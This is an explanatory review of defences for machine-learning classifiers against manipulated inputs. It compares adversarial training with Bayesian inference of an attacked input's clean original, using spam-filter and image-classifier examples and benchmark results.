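# Defending machine-learning models against manipulated inputs during training or during operation, and inferring the clean original of an attacked input

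## How inputs are manipulated and the two moments at which a model can be defended

A classifier is a computer program that assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" or "legitimate" to an email, or a digit from 0 to 9 to a scanned numeral. In machine learning, a developer collects examples with their correct labels, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its labels agree with the correct ones as often as possible. The developer then deploys the model on new, unlabeled inputs. This works as long as the new inputs come from the same source as the training examples, but that stops being true once people such as spammers, fraudsters and malware authors profit from the model's mistakes.

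An evasion attack changes an input after training so that the model gets it wrong, but leaves the model itself unchanged. In a poisoning attack, the adversary inserts or alters training examples, so the model's parameters are already corrupted when it is deployed. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, also separates attacks at the training stage from attacks at the deployment stage. Work on evasion usually assumes clean training data, so its defences come with no guarantee against poisoning.

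In their review *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) altered a picture of a handwritten 2 so slightly that a person still sees a 2, but their neural network labelled it a 7. The same attack on the whole test set cut accuracy from 99% to 62%. They also added a single word, common in legitimate mail, to spam messages. This raised the share of spam that a standard filter missed from 19% to 50% on average, though the results varied widely between repetitions.

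### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

The clean original is x, which for an email is a list of which words occur in it and for an image is a list of pixel values. The model processes the received input, x'. If nobody has tampered with the input, x' is the same as x, but the defender generally cannot tell by looking whether anyone has. The correct label is y and the model's parameters are θ. The model outputs a set of probabilities p(y|x, θ), read as "the probability of label y, given input x and parameters θ".

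A threat model specifies the attacker's goal and knowledge, and the changes the attacker can make.

An attacker may want the model to give one particular wrong label or any wrong label. In spam and fraud, attackers only want malicious inputs to pass as legitimate. A spammer, for example, has no reason to alter other people's mail. Defenders in these fields therefore often assume that legitimate inputs arrive unaltered, and the calculations below rely on this assumption.

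Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its training data, architecture and parameters. For an image model, this attacker can compute the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the model's error. The attacker changes the image in that direction, in one step or many small ones, and brings it back within the permitted limits whenever it exceeds them. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs, but recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. A black-box attacker can also build a substitute model, attack that, and use the altered inputs against the real target. Grey-box attackers fall in between, with partial knowledge of the system.

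Researchers differ on whether a defender should plan for a white-box attacker. Rios Insua and colleagues think such attackers almost never exist, except perhaps as insiders. Vassilev and colleagues accept that the white-box assumption is very strong, but defend it as a way to test a system against the worst case. Both can be right, because predicting what an opponent will do is a different task from stress-testing a defence, but the two views lead to quite different methods.

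For images, researchers usually express the permitted changes as a budget, ε (epsilon), on the distance between x and x', measured by a chosen norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses an L∞ budget of 8/255, so no pixel value changes by more than 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) reports attacks on an undefended digit classifier with an L2 budget of 2. The classifier labelled 96% of unattacked inputs correctly (its clean accuracy). Under attack, that share (its robust accuracy) fell to 32% with a single gradient step and 6% with fifty. Because robust accuracy can vary this much under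 the same budget, it is hard to interpret without knowing how strong the attack was.

A norm poorly describes the changes many attackers make. For spam, it makes more sense to count added words. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) describes software files by 76 yes-or-no features and lets the attacker flip up to four of them. Accuracy at telling types of malware apart fell from 69% to 53% after one flip and to 42% after four. Attackers outside the laboratory may not use optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The phishers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images.

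### Bayes' rule and two kinds of classifier

Bayes' rule turns a probability around. A defender who knows how often each kind of message contains certain words can work out how probable it is that a message with those words is spam:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

Here p(y) is the share of all messages with label y, p(x|y) is the probability of x among those messages, and p(x) is the overall probability of x, which makes the results add up to one.

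In an invented example, one message in five is spam, and the word "free" occurs in 40% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail. For a message containing "free", multiplying each class's share of mail by the word's frequency in that class gives 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for spam and 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for legitimate mail, so the probability of spam is two thirds. The spammer then adds "seminar", which occurs in 1% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail. If the words occur independently of each other, the products become 0.0008 and 0.004, and the probability of spam drops to 17%, which lets the message through the filter.

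A classifier that works this way is generative. It models p(x|y), what inputs of each kind look like, and gets the label from Bayes' rule. The version that treats the words as independent is naive Bayes, long the standard spam filter. A discriminative classifier models p(y|x) directly and does not model what inputs look like. Most predictive models in use, including the usual neural networks for images, are discriminative.

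The difference matters when the defender wants to correct for tampering. If spammers alter only spam, p(y) and the p(x|y) of legitimate mail stay the same. The attack changes only the probability of the received message given that it is spam. A generative classifier models that term explicitly, so the defender can replace it.

### Spam filtering as a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) made that replacement in *Adversarial Classification*, and much of the later statistical work builds on their paper. They treated spam filtering as a game between a defender and an attacker, each with costs and gains. The textbook solution would be an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone. They had the players take turns instead, because they judged an equilibrium generally intractable, since the number of possible strategies grows very quickly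 with the number of features, and because they doubted that a real opponent would play optimally.

The defender moves first and trains naive Bayes on clean data as if no attacker existed. The attacker then looks for the cheapest set of changes that gets each spam message past this filter, and makes them if they cost less than the message is worth. The defender answers by recomputing the disturbed term:

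p(x'|spam) = Σₓ p(x'|x, spam) p(x|spam)

The sum runs over every clean original that could have produced the received message. The factor p(x'|x, spam) is the attacker model, the defender's probability that the attacker would turn x into x'. Dalvi and colleagues assume that the defender can predict the attacker's move exactly, so each of these factors is either 0 or 1.

In the invented example, suppose every spammer adds "seminar" to any message that lacks it. A spam message with both "free" and "seminar" has two possible originals, one with "free" alone and one with both words. Together these originals make up 40% of spam. The product for spam goes back up to 0.08, against 0.004 for legitimate mail. The probability of spam is therefore 95%, and "seminar", which had got the message through, is now evidence of spam.

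In experiments on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages, ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 spam messages before any attack. When the attacker could add up to 20 words to a message, naive Bayes missed all 481, while the adversary-aware filter missed 93. The adversary-aware filter also blocked no legitimate messages, whereas naive Bayes had blocked two, because a message that looks like unaltered spam is probably legitimate if spammers always alter theirs. Replacing words with synonyms was harder to counter. Naive Bayes then missed 408 spam messages, and the adversary-aware filter still missed 164.

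These results are against exactly the attacker the defender had modelled, with the same costs and search procedure. They assume what game theorists call common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's goals and beliefs, and both know this. Dalvi and colleagues wrote that this was "unlikely to be the case in practice", though they thought each side could usually make a rough guess at the other's position. When they repeated the game in the setting where the attacker adds words, the defender's results alternated between two values. Words that spammers had added came to look like spam, so spammers dropped them. The words then looked innocent again, and spammers went back to using them.

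Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), soon objected that the attacker's perfect knowledge of the filter was unrealistic, and studied attackers who have to learn about it by probing. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, in *Adversarial classification* (2018), also questioned the defender's perfect knowledge. They kept the sum over possible originals but replaced the certainties with probabilities between 0 and 1. If the defender in the example thinks that a spammer adds "seminar" only half the time, the probability of spam falls from 95% to 91%. The calculation is easy, but it is much less obvious how the defender should estimate how often the spammer adds the word.

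### Before deployment or on arrival

Dalvi and colleagues trained their filter in the ordinary way and applied the correction when a message arrived. A defender can also do nearly all the work beforehand. Gallego and colleagues describe a procedure of each kind, and the altered 2 can serve as an example for both.

In an operation-time defence of this kind, the developer trains the digit classifier on clean images and also needs p(x), some account of which clean images are likely in the first place. A generative classifier supplies one. With a discriminative classifier the developer has to get it elsewhere, for instance from a separate generative model or from the stored training images. No guess about the attacker has entered the classifier so far. Then the altered image x' arrives. The defence draws up possible clean originals and weighs each by p(x|x'), which by Bayes' rule is proportional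 to p(x'|x) p(x): how likely the attacker was to turn this original into the received image, times how common such originals are. It runs the ordinary classifier on each original and averages the answers:

p(y|x') = Σₓ p(y|x) p(x|x')

In origin inference, the defender weights the possible clean originals of an input, and if most of the weight falls on images of a 2, the answer is 2. Purification, a related method, uses a single estimate of the clean original instead of the whole weighted collection, often without a model of the attacker. Origin inference does require an attacker model, but the defender needs it only when the input arrives and can revise it later without retraining the classifier.

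In a training-time defence, the developer simulates attacks on the clean examples during training, drawing altered versions from p(x'|x), and adjusts θ until the model gives the right label to these as well. Adversarial training, the best-known method of this type, uses the most damaging change within the budget. When the altered 2 arrives, the model classifies x' directly, at the usual speed, without inferring the original. The defender has to choose assumptions about the attacker before deployment, and changing them later means retraining the model because they are built into its parameters.

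Both designs start from p(x'|x), which Gallego and colleagues point out is easier to work with than p(x|x'). Simulating an attack only requires reasoning as the attacker would, whereas p(x|x') requires working backwards from the attacked input to the original. An operation-time defence has to do this for every input. In measurements by Arce and colleagues, a prediction for one digit image took 1.6 milliseconds with a standard model and 2,470 milliseconds with their slowest operation-time defence.

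### "Reactive" and "proactive"

Much of the literature calls these two designs reactive and proactive, but the terms don't mean the same thing in every paper. In the older usage, the distinction depends on whether the defender has already seen the attack. In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), a designer who retrains a spam filter on the latest spam is reactive, and one who anticipates the spammer's moves before release is proactive. Rios Insua and colleagues still used the terms this way in 2020, listing attack detection, frequent retraining and checks by experts as reactive, and the method of Naveiro and colleagues as proactive because it accounts for the attacker in advance.

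Five years later Arce and colleagues used "reactive" for protection during operation and "proactive" for protection during training. Naveiro and Ríos Insua co-wrote both papers. The change made origin inference reactive instead of proactive, and retraining on attacked examples proactive instead of reactive. *SoK* (2023), a review of defences for network intrusion detection, also divides the field by training and inference. The plainer names, training-time and operation-time defence, avoid the confusion.

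Some systems still fall between training-time and operation-time defences. Vashagh and Razavi-Far keep a deployed classifier fixed and train a second network, a verifier, on altered images designed to get past both networks. When an image arrives, the verifier estimates how probable the classifier's label is, and the system rejects the image if that probability is too low. This is an operation-time defence because it acts when the image arrives and leaves the classifier unchanged. However, the verifier's parameters depend on the attacks assumed during its training, so a new kind of attack may require a new verifier.

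## The case for building robustness in during training

A model trained to withstand attacks is an ordinary fixed model once deployed, so it always gives the same answer to the same input. Supporters of training-time defence consider this its main advantage because it keeps the model fast and, more importantly, makes its robustness easier to measure.

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) timed nine defences that run extra computation on each incoming image, either to clean it or to adjust the model. Classification took 2 to 518 times as long with these defences as with the same model without them.

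Measurement is harder because a stronger attack could lower a model's robust accuracy, so any measured figure is only an upper limit. How far to trust it depends on how well the attack works on that kind of model. Attacks on fixed models with usable gradients work well enough that researchers have standardised them. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings to tune, as the standard tool. The public leaderboard RobustBench, described in *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, uses AutoAttack to rank models. Its organisers exclude models that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation during operation, because AutoAttack can fail on these for reasons largely unrelated to robustness.

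Training-time defences can also do badly on the test. Four proposed defences on the late-2020 leaderboard scored under 2%. The entry rules exclude most operation-time defences, so the leaderboard cannot show which kind is better. It does show how well training-time defences work, with more certainty than is available for most operation-time defences.

### Training on the most damaging change

Ordinary training adjusts the parameters θ to make the average loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside this calculation:

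min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x' in S(x) of L(θ, x', y) ]

Here S(x) is the set of inputs the attacker can reach from the clean original x, such as all images within L∞ distance ε of x. This is the standard form of adversarial training, in which the inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training.

The formula is appealing because it covers attacks nobody has invented yet. If the inner maximum is close to zero for an image, the loss is small for every allowed version of that image, so no attack within the budget can fool the model on it. The defender also only has to estimate which changes are possible, not how likely each attack is.

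For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact solution. Suppose the classifier computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and outputs "yes" if the score is positive. When the correct output is "yes", the score is also the margin, the amount by which the classifier is right. With weights (2, −1) and x = (0.3, 0.2), the margin is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to ε does the most damage by lowering the first and raising the second, each by the full ε, which reduces the margin by 2ε + ε = 3ε. In general, the worst attack reduces the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The classifier is still right at ε = 0.1, where the attacked input is (0.2, 0.3) and the margin is 0.1, but it is wrong at ε = 0.2, where the attacked input is (0.1, 0.4) and the margin is −0.2.

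A second classifier, with weights (1, 0), ignores the second coordinate. Its margin on the clean original is only 0.3, but its weights sum to 1, so at ε = 0.2 it still has a margin of 0.1. A common loss for such classifiers is log(1 + e^(−margin)). On the clean original, the loss is 0.51 for the first classifier and 0.55 for the second, so ordinary training would select the first. On the worst allowed input at ε = 0.2, the losses are 0.80 and 0.64, so adversarial training would select the second. If the second coordinate carries real information about the label, the second classifier loses that information, which is one way robustness can reduce accuracy on clean inputs.

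### Projected gradient descent

In a neural network the gradient changes as the image changes, so the inner maximum has no simple formula. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent. (The method climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative.) For each training image it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the clean original.
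2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss, using only the sign of the gradient.
4. Project the result back: reset any pixel that has left the permitted range to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

For example, with a budget of 8, a pixel with an original value of 100 can range from 92 to 108. If it starts at 103 and the gradient stays positive, steps of 2 take it to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection brings it back to 108. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8.

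The training procedure then updates θ on the altered image as if it were an ordinary training example. Danskin's theorem justifies this update if the loss function is smooth and the attack finds its true maximum. Neither condition strictly holds for these networks, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

Adversarial training protects against every allowed attack only if its search finds something close to the worst case. To check this, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different altered images, but the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients would do much better. These results are good evidence, but not proof, that the search comes close to the worst case, so the claim that adversarial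 training protects against every allowed attack is empirical in practice.

They also found that training against a weak attack can be useless. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε, which is the best possible attack on a linear classifier. When ε was large, networks trained against this method learned to classify the images it produced but had no robustness to the multi-step attack. Small networks trained against the multi-step attack gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training made them accurate. Robust classification seems to need a larger network than ordinary classification does.

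Their best model for handwritten digits classified 98.8% of clean images correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried, which could change each pixel's brightness by up to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. Three years later, RobustBench listed their CIFAR-10 model at 44.04% under AutoAttack, while an undefended model scored 0%. Their model's score fell by less than two points after three years of better attacks, which is probably the best single argument that the method works.

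### Accuracy, stability and proof

The adversarial loss mixes up two failures. A model can have a high loss on x' because it would have been wrong about x anyway, or because the attack changed its answer. TRADES, a training method from 2019, separates them:

L(θ, x, y) + β × max over x' in S(x) of the distance between p(·|x, θ) and p(·|x', θ)

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean original. The second measures how far an attack can move the model's probabilities. In the linear example at ε = 0.2, the standard conversion from score to probability gives "yes" 60% on the clean original and 45% on the attacked input. The first term depends on the 60%, and the second on the gap between 60% and 45%. The developer sets β according to how much accuracy they are willing to lose for stability. Because the second term does not involve the correct label y, it can also use unlabelled images.

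Logit pairing, from 2018, uses a similar idea. It keeps the adversarial loss and adds a penalty proportional to the squared difference between the logits for x and x'. Logits are the raw scores a network computes before converting them into probabilities. In the example, the score moves from 0.4 to −0.2, so the squared difference is 0.36.

Most leading recipes now include TRADES, though it doesn't always outperform plain adversarial training. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) trained a small network with each method. They got 84.6% clean and 49.1% robust accuracy from plain adversarial training, and 83.0% and 47.0% from TRADES with the β they chose.

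All of these methods search for a damaging x', and a failed search doesn't prove that none exists. Certified training replaces the search with a calculation. One version passes the whole set of allowed images through the network at once, tracking the lowest and highest value each unit could take, and trains on the worst output consistent with those ranges. If the correct label still scores highest in that worst case, no attack within the budget can change the answer. For the linear classifier this gives 0.4 − 3ε, which is exact. In a deep network the ranges grow looser from layer to layer, so the calculation overstates the danger, and training to keep the ranges narrow reduces accuracy. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* that an exact calculation is NP-complete, which makes it impractical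 for large networks. According to Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, defences with provable guarantees often either slow predictions considerably or do worse against actual attacks than adversarial training.

### Where robust accuracy stands

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with undefended ones. The table combines Bunzel's figures for the leading models with Amini and colleagues' figures for the same models before a final add-on was applied. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet consists of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. All figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

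| Benchmark and budget | Best undefended model, clean | Robust leader, clean | Robust leader, under AutoAttack | Leader without add-on, under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 99.5 | 93.6 | 75.28 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 99.5 | 95.5 | 87.28 | 84.97 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 96.1 | 75.1 | 44.78 | 42.67 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 91.0 | 78.8 | 62.12 | 59.56 |

In July 2026 the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024, so these records have stood for about two years. Researchers still use the models. For example, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used 17 robust ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench in its experiments.

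The add-on is MeanSparse, and all four leaders use it. After adversarial training, Amini and colleagues freeze the network and insert an operation that replaces any internal value close to its average with the average itself. These small deviations contribute little to clean accuracy, but an attacker can exploit them. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the operation also hides part of the gradient, which can make a gradient-based attack look weaker than it is. They therefore tested a small network with an attack designed around the add-on. Robust accuracy fell from 53.9% to 53.6%, compared with 51.6% without the add-on. This is reassuring, but the small network is very different from the record holders, so the last column of the table is the safer guide to what training itself achieves.

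The 73.71% model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It was trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 real training images and 300 million different synthetic images produced by generative models. The real images were repeated so that training used one real image for every seven synthetic ones. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

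Figures from Amini and colleagues suggest why so much data helps. A leading CIFAR-10 network, before the add-on, withstood a strong attack on 94.7% of its training images but only 73.5% of the test images. On clean images, the gap was six points. Much of the resistance the network had learned on its training images didn't carry over to new ones. With too little data, robustness on new images can decline as training goes on.

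Huang and colleagues report results for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of synthetic data. With no synthetic images, clean accuracy was 84.6% and robust accuracy was 55.3%. With one million synthetic images, these rose to 91.1% and 63.4%, and with 20 million and longer training, to 92.4% and 67.3%. The networks differed somewhat, but both kinds of accuracy rose together.

Most of these images come from diffusion models, which generate a picture by gradually removing noise. Huang and colleagues also trained the classifier to match the diffusion model's internal description of each image. This raised the robust accuracy of their best CIFAR-10 model from 71.3% to 72.0%, and that of one ImageNet model from 54.3% to 56.4%. Clean accuracy rose in both cases. The gains are small but improve on a strong recipe, and the models remain below the leaders.

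### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues also asked how much further the same approach could go. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on synthetic datasets of different sizes and qualities, and fitted the loss under attack to a formula:

loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow, but E remains. Better synthetic images lower both B and E.

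According to the formula, the best use of the previous record holder's computing budget was to train a much smaller model on more images. In a test, a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.6% robust accuracy, compared with 70.7% for the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters.

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that even with unlimited, perfectly realistic training images, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, which they estimate as 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024. The prediction extrapolates across roughly nine orders of magnitude from models of a single type, so the exact figures deserve little trust. Still, the result strongly suggests that better methods would help more than larger training runs.

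The ceiling may have more to do with the test than with the models. Three members of the team and GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 attacked images (out of 10,000) that the record model got wrong. They judged that 727 no longer showed a recognisable example of the labelled class, and some plainly showed a different one. If people would have correctly classified every image the model got right, average human accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. Without the 727 images, the model's score rises to 79.5% and the human average to 96.5%. Three colleagues are a very small sample, but if they are roughly right, about seven of the model's 26 missing percentage points come from images nobody could classify correctly, and the other 19 are genuine failures.

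### The loss of clean accuracy

The usual objection to adversarial training is that it makes a model worse at its normal task. Bunzel found that robust models score on average 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points below the best undefended model, depending on the benchmark. Part of this gap exists because the best undefended models use different, stronger designs. Compared with undefended models of the same or a similar design, the average gap is 3.5 to 17.5 points.

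Even the matched comparison can be biased in favour of the robust models, because about a quarter of those in the CIFAR-10 L∞ group had extra training data and their undefended matches may not have. ImageNet gives the cleanest comparison, since 29 of its 30 robust models used no extra data and every one has an exact match in design. The average loss there is 8.5 points. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) had earlier estimated a similar loss of about 10% for its ImageNet models.

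Supporters of the method reply that the gap is shrinking. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024. Larger models also seem to help. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022), they were more accurate under adversarial training, although ordinary training still gave the best clean accuracy overall.

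The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the budget and the task. *RobustART* (2021) reports that adversarial training with a tiny budget of 0.5/255 raised the clean accuracy of transformers, a newer type of network, but lowered that of older convolutional ones. Fink and colleagues studied a classifier that helps operators align equipment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, and allowed only changes that resemble plausible sensor noise. Further training on attacked examples raised its robust accuracy by up to 18.6% without lowering its clean accuracy. However, according to theoretical work cited by Bunzel, some trade-off is inherent in the problem. These results can still be consistent with that, since a small budget may rule out only features that the model never needed.

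Whether robustness is worth the loss of accuracy on clean images depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose an undefended CIFAR-10 model gets 99.5% of clean images right and every attacked image wrong, while the robust model without the add-on gets 93.7% of clean images and 73.7% of attacked images right. The robust model makes fewer mistakes overall once more than about 7% of inputs are attacks. For ImageNet, the same calculation gives about 17%. A spam filter faces attack rates well above these thresholds, while a photo-sorting program faces rates far below them. But the calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. Where a single successful attack does great harm, the robust model can be the better choice at much lower attack rates.

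### The cost of training

Adversarial training also requires a lot of compute. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, the usual ten-step attack makes each training step take about nine times as much compute as normal, before counting the larger models and datasets.

The standard reply is that the developer does this extra computation once, whereas an operation-time defence adds computation to every prediction. The developer can also use more computation in training to reduce the amount needed in operation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a model half the most efficient size can reach the same robustness with only about 10% more training computation, and the smaller model then needs less computation for each prediction.

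Developers can also start from an existing model. Huang and colleagues began their main ImageNet runs from networks others had trained, and the CERN team adapted a classifier already in use. Using fewer attack steps in training also saves money, up to a point. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, the largest model reached a disappointing 43.8% robust accuracy at first, and training it against a two-step attack raised this to 47.6%.

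However, the developer can avoid retraining only if the threat stays the same. Retraining a small classifier for a new threat is a nuisance, but for a model that needed 300 million synthetic images, the computation required could justify leaving the parameters alone and dealing with the attack when the input arrives.

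## The case for inferring the clean original when an input arrives

A spammer who adds the word "meeting" to an advertisement for a fake prize is still sending spam. The correct label depends on the original message, and the added word changes only what the filter reads. A classifier trained on clean data has learned how labels relate to clean inputs, so supporters of origin inference argue that the defender should apply it to the clean original and use the received input only as evidence of what that original was.

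Gallego and colleagues start with the simple case of a defender who knows exactly what the attacker did and can reverse it. This defender would recover the original input and classify it. Real defenders know neither the change nor the original, so they have to weigh the possible originals by their probability.

*Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Gallego Alcalá, 2021) distinguishes two probabilities, using X for the unknown original message and X' for the message that arrives. An ordinary filter computes p(y|X = x'), the probability of each label y assuming the received message x' is the original. The defender needs p(y|X' = x'), the probability of each label given that x' arrived. The two are equal when nobody tampers with messages. Otherwise, the defender can still estimate the first from clean training data, but the second also depends on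 how attackers change messages.

Naveiro and colleagues compute the second probability by replacing the certainties in Dalvi and colleagues' sum with probabilities. They call their method ACRA, for adversarial classification based on adversarial risk analysis.

### Deriving the rule

ACRA deals with two classes, malicious and innocent. It assumes that the training data are clean, that attackers alter only malicious inputs, and that a given attack on a given input always has the same result. The defender also needs a utility u(d, y), a number for how good or bad decision d is when the true label is y. The rule then follows in four steps:

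1. The best decision is the one with the highest expected utility, which is u(d, malicious) p(malicious|x') + u(d, innocent) p(innocent|x').
2. By Bayes' rule, p(y|x') is p(y) p(x'|y) divided by p(x'). The divisor is the same for both decisions, so the defender can drop it.
3. Innocent inputs arrive unaltered, so p(x'|innocent) is the value the classifier learned from clean data.
4. A malicious input may have started as something else. The defender takes each possible original x, multiplies its probability among malicious inputs by the probability that the attacker would turn it into x', and adds up the results.

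The defender therefore chooses the decision d that maximises

u(d, malicious) p(malicious) Σₓ p(x|malicious) p(x'|x, malicious) + u(d, innocent) p(innocent) p(x'|innocent)

The received input is one of the possible originals, because the attacker may not have changed it. If attackers also altered innocent inputs, a second sum of the same kind would replace p(x'|innocent).

The rule amounts to comparing the sum with a threshold. Let B be how much worse it is to block an innocent input than to let it pass, and M how much worse it is to let a malicious input pass than to block it. The defender blocks the input if

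Σₓ p(x|malicious) p(x'|x, malicious) > (B/M) × p(innocent) p(x'|innocent) / p(malicious)

Only the left side involves the attacker. Everything on the right comes from clean data and from the defender's own preferences.

### A filter with two words

Suppose a spam filter checks each message for two words, "prize" and "meeting", and represents a message that contains only "prize" as (1,0). Spam makes up 40% of mail. "Prize" occurs in 80% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail, and "meeting" occurs in 5% of spam and 50% of legitimate mail. Within each class, the two words occur independently.

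A message containing both words arrives. If the filter ignores attacks, the product for spam is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.016 and the product for legitimate mail is 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.03. The probability of spam is 0.016/0.046, or 35%, and the filter lets the message through.

Now suppose the defender thinks a spammer with a (1,0) message adds "meeting" with probability 0.7, and that no spammer adds "prize". The table lists what each possible original contributes to the sum.

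| Original | Share of spam with this form | Probability that the spammer turns it into (1,1) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |
| (1,0) | 0.76 | 0.7 | 0.532 |
| (0,1) | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,0) | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

The sum is 0.572, compared with the 0.04 that the ordinary filter used. Multiplying it by the 40% share of spam gives 0.2288, while the figure for legitimate mail is still 0.03. The two total 0.2588, so the probability of spam rises to 0.2288 / 0.2588, or 88%. The same figures can be used to infer the original message. It was (1,0) with probability 0.4 × 0.532 / 0.2588, or 82%, and there is an 18% chance that nobody altered it.

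The defender doesn't always need a precise attack probability. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the threshold for the sum is 0.075, and the filter blocks this message as long as spammers add "meeting" more than about 5% of the time. If instead a correct decision is worth 1, a missed spam message −1 and a blocked legitimate message −10, the threshold rises to 0.41, and the filter blocks the message only if spammers add the word more than about 49% of the time. A rough guess is enough in the first case but could easily lead to the wrong decision in the second.

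### Forecasting an opponent who hides information

Naveiro and colleagues obtain attack probabilities from adversarial risk analysis, a method for making decisions against intelligent opponents, introduced in *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009). The defender models the opponent's decision, puts probabilities on everything unknown about it, and works out how likely the opponent is to make each choice. The defender then picks the best response to that forecast.

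*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) covers the simplest case, in which the opponent either acts or does nothing. Acting is worthwhile if the chance of success is greater than the value of doing nothing, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the defender estimates the chance of success at 0.6 and the value of doing nothing at 0.5. If these figures were certain, the opponent would certainly act. If the defender's estimate of the gap between them has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the probability that the opponent acts is 84%. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it is 69%.

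Usually the defender is unsure about more than two numbers. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, sort these uncertainties into three kinds and illustrate them with a sealed-bid auction for a rare book. A bidder may not know the book's condition, and therefore what winning it would be worth. The bidder also doesn't know how much the rival values the book or can afford to pay. Finally, the bidder doesn't know whether the rival will calculate an equilibrium or just offer some fraction of what the book seems worth. The bidder can assign probabilities to all of these unknowns, for example one third to each of three ways the rival might reason.

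Supporters of the method prefer it to ordinary game theory mainly because game theory assumes common knowledge, meaning that the players know each other's aims and beliefs. Spammers, fraudsters and terrorists hide theirs, so a defender doesn't really know them. Some games allow for secrets by giving each player a private "type", but they still assume that all players share the same probabilities for the types. Rios, Rios Insua and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, list this common prior among game theory's unrealistic assumptions. Banks and colleagues add that people often don't behave as the theory predicts and that many games have several equilibria, with no clear way to choose between them.

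They also object that game theory tends to assume the most damaging attack, which leads to excessive protection when real opponents are less ruthless. The same objection could apply to adversarial training. ACRA uses likelihoods, so it can ignore attacks that opponents are unlikely to make, but the defender has to estimate those likelihoods.

Banks and colleagues admit that none of their objections to game theory is decisive. The general idea of putting one's own probabilities on an opponent's choice dates from the early 1980s, and prominent game theorists, including John Harsanyi and Roger Myerson, criticised it. Its supporters also long lacked a formal procedure for finding those probabilities, which adversarial risk analysis provides.

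Banks and colleagues show that adversarial risk analysis and a game with private types lead to the same decision if the attacker moves after seeing the defender's choice, because the probabilities of the types serve the same purpose as the defender's forecast. The answers can differ if both sides move without seeing each other's choice.

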